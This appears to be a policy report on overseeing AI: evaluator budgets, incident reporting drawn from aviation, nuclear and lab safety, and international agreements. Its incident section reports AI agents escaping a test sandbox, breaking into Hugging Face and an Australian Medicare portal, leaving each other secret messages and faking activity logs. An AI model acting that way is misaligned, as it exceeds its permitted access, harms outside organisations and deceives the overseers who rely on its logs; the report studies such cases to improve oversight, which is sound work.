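A legislature that increases an overseer's budget can therefore ask it to publish how many staff hours each review takes and which questions changed the decision. If reviews of similar products take more hours over time and few questions change the decision, the sceptics are probably right. The danger of delay from CAISI is still small because it can't block a release, but it would become real under some bills in Congress.

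### Judging a budget by its workload

Comparisons with total spending are a poor guide to what an overseer needs, because they don't show what the money would be for. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. But Britain's £66 million is about 0.005 percent of its public spending, and the same share of American federal spending is closer to $350 million.

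It is better to base an oversight budget on the work required. The IAEA's traditional inspection goals depended on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a bomb. The agency aimed to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. These goals give a rough estimate of how many inspections each site needs, and so how many inspectors. The estimate also shows when a budget is falling behind. The amount of material under safeguards grew by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2022, while the regular budget grew little in real terms. Remote cameras and better analysis made up some of the difference, so the agency may still have met its goals, but having those goals at least allowed its members to ask whether it had.

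IFP similarly estimates the cost of the tasks that the Trump administration has given CAISI. Its estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government. Support staff, computing and contracts bring the total to as much as $84 million. A basic version would cost $26 million, close to what the White House requested for 2027.

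A list like this is useful because readers can dispute each item. For example, some of the $10.2 million would go towards making American standards dominant abroad, which is promotion more than oversight. The estimate also sets computing costs at only 8 percent of staff and overhead, which looks low for a center that has to run the most expensive models many times.

A government that hires enough testers for the average workload can still have too few when several models are released at once. Suppose six developers each release four important models a year, and testing one takes nine people four weeks. That is 24 models and 864 person-weeks, or about 20 full-time staff if each works 44 weeks a year. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost about $7 million. But if four developers release models in the same month and the government has 30 days to review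 them, it needs 36 testers at once. With only 20, it must test two models properly and neglect the others, or test all four badly. These figures also leave out designing new tests and retesting models that developers have changed.

The EU AI Office has more to do than this, because it can demand documents, commission evaluations and order a company to withdraw a model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers it badly under-resourced. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills its 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two main units will have about 111 staff. Whether this is enough depends on how many investigations the office opens and how hard the companies fight them, which will become clearer after a year or two of enforcement.

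Legislators could ask any AI evaluator what share of the year's important models it tested before release, how many days it had with each, and how many of the serious faults it found were fixed by the developer. Some evidence is already public. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, and Congress could ask to see them before deciding the center's next budget.

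## Learning from accidents and near misses

Even a well-funded evaluator will miss some faults before a release, so regulators also need a way to learn from what goes wrong afterwards. Civil aviation has the most developed system for this. It works because people report accidents, and the much more common near misses, to organisations that have little power to punish them.

### How an air accident becomes a new rule

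The process starts when an American airline or pilot notifies the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). They must do so immediately after any accident and after certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands unhurt.

Investigators then collect wreckage, recordings and maintenance records, and interview witnesses. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the board handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and tries to finish each investigation within 12 to 24 months. It is too small to do this alone, so it asks the manufacturer, the airline and others to lend specialists. Under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System*, companies may not send lawyers, and their specialists check the facts but take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* still questions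 how independent the investigations are when the board relies so heavily on outside help. The board puts the factual reports and the companies' proposed findings in a public file, which is a partial safeguard.

The board cannot fine anyone or take away a licence. Its investigations have no opposing sides and do not assign blame, as the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* explains, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The FAA can still punish a pilot or an airline, but it has to make its own case. Because the board is independent of the FAA, it can name the regulator's mistakes as a cause of an accident.

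After a major accident, the five members of the US National Transportation Safety Board vote in public on the probable cause and on safety recommendations. If a recommendation is for the Federal Aviation Administration, the transportation department must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board's staff then track what happens and publish whether they consider the response acceptable.

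A regulator can still choose not to require a recommended safety fix. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the FAA let the manufacturer make them voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

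In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme for near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Its analysts read each report and may phone the writer for details before removing anything that identifies the people involved. They alert the FAA or the airlines to urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports.

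Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot reports a violation to NASA within ten days and the FAA learns about it in some other way, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, though it can still record the violation. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

Encouraging crews to report near misses raises the chance of learning about a hazard before it causes a crash. Suppose a confusing procedure causes a near miss once in 10,000 flights and a crash once in a million. On average, there will be 100 near misses for every crash. If crews report 1 percent of them, the first report is as likely to come after the first crash as before it. If crews report 20 percent, the chance that a report comes before the first crash is 20/21, or about 95 percent.

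But somebody has to act on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA's own data showed more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters had come close near that airport. On 85 of those occasions, the aircraft had been within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

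### How much safer flying became, and why

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977. From 2018 to 2022, the rate was one per 13.7 million, about 39 times lower.

In the United States, the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. The team studied past accidents, estimated how much risk each possible remedy would remove, and agreed on a list that its members would adopt, mostly without waiting for new rules. The risk of death on American airlines fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The FAA attributes this to new aircraft and regulations as well as to the team's work. The baseline for the FAA's matching goal was 1994 to 1996, a period with several terrible crashes, so some improvement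 was likely anyway.

Better machines explain part of the long decline. Jet engines fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced, and modern instruments show pilots where they are in cloud or darkness. But governance often determined how soon every airline had the new equipment. After the TWA crash in Virginia, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Congress made collision-avoidance equipment compulsory after two aircraft collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986.

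Barnett and Torra found that the death rate in air travel from 2018 to 2022 was about 36 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Airlines everywhere buy many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so equipment alone can't explain the difference. Oversight doesn't explain all of it either, because the safest countries are also mostly richer, with better airports and newer aircraft.

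Private flying shows that reporting and investigation are not enough by themselves. American private pilots have the same accident investigators as airlines and can report to the same NASA scheme, but they have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, US passenger airlines would have had about 2,400 fatal accidents between February 2009 and January 2025. In that period, they had no crash that killed more than one person. Airlines also have two professional pilots in the cockpit, regular simulator training and a regulator that can make them install safety equipment. Reporting and investigation probably do the most good when the people who receive the lessons have the money to apply them and are required to do so.

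### The warning before Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and closed off the line. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power and suffered no damage.

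Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, realised that the same mistake at higher power could leave the core without enough water. In February 1978 he asked the company to send its customers new instructions. His memo stalled in internal discussion, and the company did not send them. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also pursued the problem for months. He finally got a meeting with two commissioners six days before the accident.

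On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, which was running at nearly full power. The operators again cut back the emergency water. Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission found that these valves had stuck open nine times before at the company's plants, and that the company had not told its customers.

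The people who knew about the danger had no reliable way to warn the operators. The NRC responded by creating an office to analyse events at all plants, and the industry's new inspection body set up a network for sharing reports of them. Plants must now telephone the NRC within hours of a serious event and send a written report within 60 days, and the NRC publishes both. This system is similar to aviation's, except that the regulator also investigates most events itself, so it may have to judge its own mistakes.

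### Patchy records of laboratory accidents

Nobody can calculate a similar accident rate for American biology laboratories. Those that work with the most dangerous listed pathogens must report any release or loss to the federal government, and those with NIH funding must report accidents with engineered DNA. A private laboratory that works with an unlisted pathogen may not have to report accidents to the federal government at all. Without a full count of accidents, or of the people and experiments at risk, a rise in reports could mean that laboratories have become more dangerous or that they are reporting a larger share of their accidents.

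Even the existing reporting duties depend on laboratories admitting their mistakes. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory accident. The law required the university to report the infection, but it did not. The government learned about it the following year, after a small campaign group obtained university documents through a public records request. The government suspended the university's work on listed pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

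Canada has required licensed laboratories to report exposures to human pathogens since 2015 and publishes yearly analyses of the causes. The United States could do the same, though researchers would need some confidence that an honest report would not end their funding.

### What AI developers must report

California, New York and the European Union have each written reporting duties for AI. (Illinois's frontier AI law includes incident reporting too.)

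| Rule | Normal deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days at most, less for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident | National authorities |
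| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Learning that the model was involved | EU AI Office |

New York's deadline is shorter, and a company cannot postpone it by delaying a formal conclusion. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

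The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and the second is loss of control of a model, but each counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is harm on the scale of the catastrophes that SB 53 covers, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

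Deception is therefore the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if it harms nobody. Under a similar rule, an airline would not have to report an in-flight fire if everyone got out safely.

The EU's duty for high-risk systems covers a wider range of harms, including serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. It applies to systems for particular uses, such as medical devices or hiring, rather than to frontier models in general. The European Commission expected it to apply from August 2026, but early that year the EU was considering postponing its high-risk rules, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The code of practice is closer to what frontier developers need because it specifically covers cyberattacks. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.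 It is less clear how far these duties apply to models still used only internally.

### Testing the rules on the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A California official told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the state's AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributed this partly to an exemption for safety evaluations.

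The exemption is narrower than that. It covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking. Later in August, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This behavior looks much closer to a reportable incident, although lawyers could still dispute whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The official had spoken before these findings came out, which is a good reason to have an investigator who does not rely on the company's first account.

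OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could investigate, which an airline cannot do with the NTSB. Mission Local reports that the two groups examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. It also reports that they agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem.

The other OpenAI case is a better test of deadlines. In June an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents released to the Australian parliament.

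| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |
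| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have required one by 15 August. OpenAI took at least 29 days. But neither state's definition seems to cover a breach that injured no one and did limited damage, and a report would have gone to officials in California or New York rather than to the Australians. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before the breach was discovered. To shorten that period, a rule would also have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in.

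The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the officials responsible for AI. New York will require each large developer to name three people officials can contact. Governments need to give developers a similar contact for urgent reports.

Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI had published its own. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reported that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to review its past hacking tests. It went through more than 141,000 records and announced on 30 July that its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them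 connected. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. It disclosed a fourth case in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

OpenAI's published mistake led another company to find its own within nine days, a much better result than what happened between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. But this depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. The state laws would not have produced the same result, because they exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's emergency office will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027, and New York's will start in 2028. Developers need to hide details that would help attackers,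 but warning others to check whether their tests have internet access would not reveal any.

Voluntary disclosure can also be risky for the company. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. Aviation protects people who promptly report unintentional errors, but not in cases of serious harm or concealment. That compromise would suit AI better than full immunity, which would be a mistake because some incidents may involve real negligence. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law, but it doesn't give engineers in general a confidential place to report ordinary near misses.

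### Proposals to widen the duties

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let officials order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, also recommends that the government receive enough information about serious incidents, and raises the question of how officials should sort the reports.

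Sorting serious incidents from minor ones could be a problem. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of agent runs. If even one run in a million involved some minor unauthorised action, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Legislators could create separate reporting routes, as aviation does. Whenever a model entered an outsider's system without permission, its developer would have to promptly notify the government and the system's owner at the same time. Staff could report lesser problems to a confidential scheme run by a body with no power to punish them.

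### A checklist for an incident system

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Who must report? | The company has a duty to report, its staff have a protected route of their own, and the victim hears as soon as the government does |
| What counts? | The definition includes dangerous events that happened to injure no one |
| Who investigates? | The investigator is independent of both the company and the regulator, has a legal right to evidence, and sets the scope |
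| Who sees the result? | Other developers get it in time to check their own systems, and the public can read the main findings |
| Does anyone track the fixes? | Whoever receives a recommendation must answer by a set date, and refusals are public |

A reviewer can apply these questions to a past incident and work out what the system would have required on each day. This often reveals gaps that are hard to see in the text of a law, such as a deadline that starts too late or a report that goes to the wrong government.

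The number of reports is a poor measure of success. If reports of minor problems rise while serious accidents become rarer, people probably trust the system. If these reports suddenly fall, the reviewer should find out whether staff are making fewer mistakes or just reporting fewer of them.

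## Agreeing limits between countries

An AI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and Australia found out because an American company chose to send an email. No treaty required anyone to report the break-in. National laws have little power over foreign laboratories and armies, so governments sometimes try to agree limits with each other, including with rivals who may cheat.

Such an agreement must settle what it limits, how members will know whether the others comply, what a violator loses and what a member gains. Large gains can partly make up for weak inspection. Suppose a secret weapons programme is worth 100 to a government if nobody discovers it, while discovery would end the programme and cost the government 100 in sanctions. If inspectors have a probability p of discovering it, cheating is a bad bet when

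p × 100 > (1 − p) × 100,

so p must be above 50 percent. If a violator would also lose trade worth 300 that only members enjoy, the left side becomes p × 400, and a probability just above 20 percent is enough. Some governments will accept almost any loss to get a bomb, so this arithmetic won't predict every case.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the United Nations had just created a commission to study how to control them. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), these experts thought inspecting national plants would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own all uranium mines and run every activity that could lead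 to a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would have all of them if the scheme collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it considerably. In June he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

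| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | An international authority, which also owns the mines | An international authority, but private companies keep mining and refining | National governments |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of a staged process | At the end of a staged process | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
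| What happens to violators | No automatic punishment | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Each country punishes violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto remains |

In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. After Hiroshima he had committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians generally think Stalin was unlikely to agree to any form of international control.

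But the American terms also gave him good reasons to refuse. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs until late in the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. A survey could also have revealed targets for American bombers, at a time when some American generals favoured preventive war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues concluding that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

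Historians disagree about American motives too. Oppenheimer's group seems to have believed its plan could work. Baruch may have wanted to protect the United States if the Soviets broke the deal, or to keep a place for private companies. One historian calls his version a propaganda ploy. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter the larger Soviet army in Europe, and were in no hurry because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. One war plan was based on the assumption that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

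Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the Security Council veto, which mattered less than he thought. If a country had started building bombs in secret, the scheme would have collapsed with or without the veto, and the other countries could have gone to war without the Council's permission.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The hardest to remove was the conflict between transparency and security, since any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. They think the plan could have succeeded only in a very different world, perhaps one in which the two countries had equal forces. Because the United States never offered terms that exposed both sides equally, nobody can be sure that Stalin would have rejected them, though Gromyko's recollection suggests he would have.

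### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA, founded eleven years after Baruch's speech, owns no mines or power plants. It carries out its most important inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament in good faith.

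Inspectors account for nuclear material much as auditors track cash. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors find only 542, 8 kilograms are missing, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

Accounting for plutonium gets harder as plants get bigger. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant should separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a full year of operation. If measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the records could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody has stolen any. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and unannounced visits.

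Accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years to check only the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

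Inspectors in North Korea detected cheating but could not stop it. In 1992 the government said it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams, but the IAEA's samples showed that it had done so several times. North Korea refused a closer inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Any member may leave with three months' notice, so a country can accept technical help as a member, then leave and build weapons.

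South Africa is the most successful case. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors then went through years of production records and found no sign that it had held back any weapons material.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. This is partly because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because of American pressure. South Korea and Taiwan dropped secret weapons work mainly because the United States threatened to withdraw support they depended on. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

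### Aviation and access to markets

Winston Churchill was among those who wanted to internationalise air power between the wars, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), left aircraft in national and private hands. The convention requires each country to accept other countries' aircraft certificates and pilots' licences if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country that ignores the standards therefore risks having other countries turn its airlines away.

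ICAO audits national regulators but cannot fine them or ground their airlines. The United States applies stronger pressure. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the FAA began rating the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. If a regulator falls short of ICAO standards, its country's airlines can keep their existing American flights but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights as their own.

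India lost its top rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015 after hiring more safety inspectors. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. Both governments had known about ICAO's standards for decades, so they probably hurried because the downgrade threatened their airlines' business.

This approach works because countries want what the large markets offer. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, by which time Aeroflot was flying to New York. The approach also depends on the competence of whoever issues the certificates. Other countries let the 737 MAX fly largely because they trusted the FAA's approval.

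### The Biological Weapons Convention

Countries agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention quickly, partly because they left out inspections. Britain proposed a draft in 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons that November, and governments began signing the treaty in April 1972. It bans making or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a laboratory breaks the rule may therefore depend on its purpose, and inspectors can't measure purpose the way they measure plutonium. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

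The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add some verification. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, an international body would visit a random selection of them, and members could demand an investigation if they suspected a violation.

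The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would endanger commercial secrets and biodefence research without catching cheats. Many American allies still wanted the protocol. That September the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a test of a model germ bomb. The revelations made some critics suspect that Washington had other reasons to avoid visits.

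The American objection had some merit. UN inspectors in Iraq after 1991 had far stronger powers than the protocol would have provided, yet Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. A fermenter can make a vaccine one month and anthrax the next. But an investigation soon after the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have had a fair chance of disproving the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused it. The protocol might therefore have been useful even though it could never have proved that a country was complying.

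### How the four compare

| Design | Can members verify compliance? | Why join? | Speed of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | In principle, but only with access that the Soviet Union would not accept | Each side would give up an advantage before it could trust the other | None, after less than seven months of talks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Well for declared material, less well for secret sites | Nuclear technology, and fewer neighbours with bombs | About six and a half years from a UN resolution to signing |
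| ICAO and American ratings | Well, because a regulator's records and staff are open to auditors | Air routes and passengers | About five weeks for the treaty text, and the ratings needed no treaty |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly at all | Little direct benefit beyond a shared ban | Under three years from draft to signing |

None of the four combines quick agreement with strong inspection of a rival's military work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest, but its compulsory inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The superpowers eventually let each other's inspectors into missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987, 41 years after Baruch's proposal.

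### Chips in place of plutonium

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the IAEA. Hatz finds nuclear models especially common in proposals about catastrophic risks. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) sensibly suggests that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that someone can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model.

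Training a frontier model meets the condition about resources, and the obvious asset to monitor is the advanced chip. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations would therefore take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Inspectors could reasonably hope to find a data centre of that size. But if the computation needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months, about 3,600 chips would be enough two years later.

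Chips are also harder to account for than plutonium. They give off no radiation, companies have already sold millions of them, and a chip that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that runs a film recommendation system. Researchers have proposed tamper-resistant records of each chip's work, but no arms agreement has yet relied on them. Someone who steals a trained model's weights can also run it with far fewer chips than training it required.

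The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. China receives nothing in return, so the restrictions are not an agreement, and China has a strong reason to make its own chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, is closer to the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate their frontier AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely and limit the supply of key inputs to countries that stay out. Critics object that such clubs divide the world into countries that have the technology and countries that don't, as the treaty did.

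Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability would mean. In the meantime, negotiators could at least avoid Baruch's mistake of asking the other side to disclose first. If Washington demanded a count of China's chips before opening its own data centres to inspection, Beijing might well raise the same objection that Wallace made to Baruch's plan. Both countries could instead declare their largest data centres on the same day.

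### What the United States and China wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and planned the first US–China talks on it under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After Xi visited Washington that September, both governments published commitments. Item seven of the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) sets up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it calls the technology "SI" and schedules the next meeting "by" November instead of "in" November.

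Neither text limits what anyone may build or provides for checks or penalties. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working-level contacts.

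Governments have settled such details quickly before. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect their safety. The notice must include the time, place and likely cause. An AI version could require notice whenever a model enters a computer system in the other country without permission.

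Communication between countries also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Countries may also find it difficult to report honestly, because describing what a model did can reveal what it can do. Hatz cites Ding's work on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust for much the same reason.

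Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

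| Commitment in 2026 | Form | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written by both governments in September | Nothing |
| Incident channel | Written by both governments in September | Nothing, and neither text defines an incident |
| AI "always under human control" | Written in China's account in November | Nothing specific |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Spoken by Bessent in November | Military use, if both governments hold to it |
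| "Joint guardrails" | Spoken by Trump in November | Unknown |

An unwritten promise is easy to deny or reinterpret. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Bessent's version is broader but much vaguer. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice is involved in each decision, but an outsider could not tell how carefully the officer looked.

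### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the proposed "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026). It has four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and is kept away from "bad actors". The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

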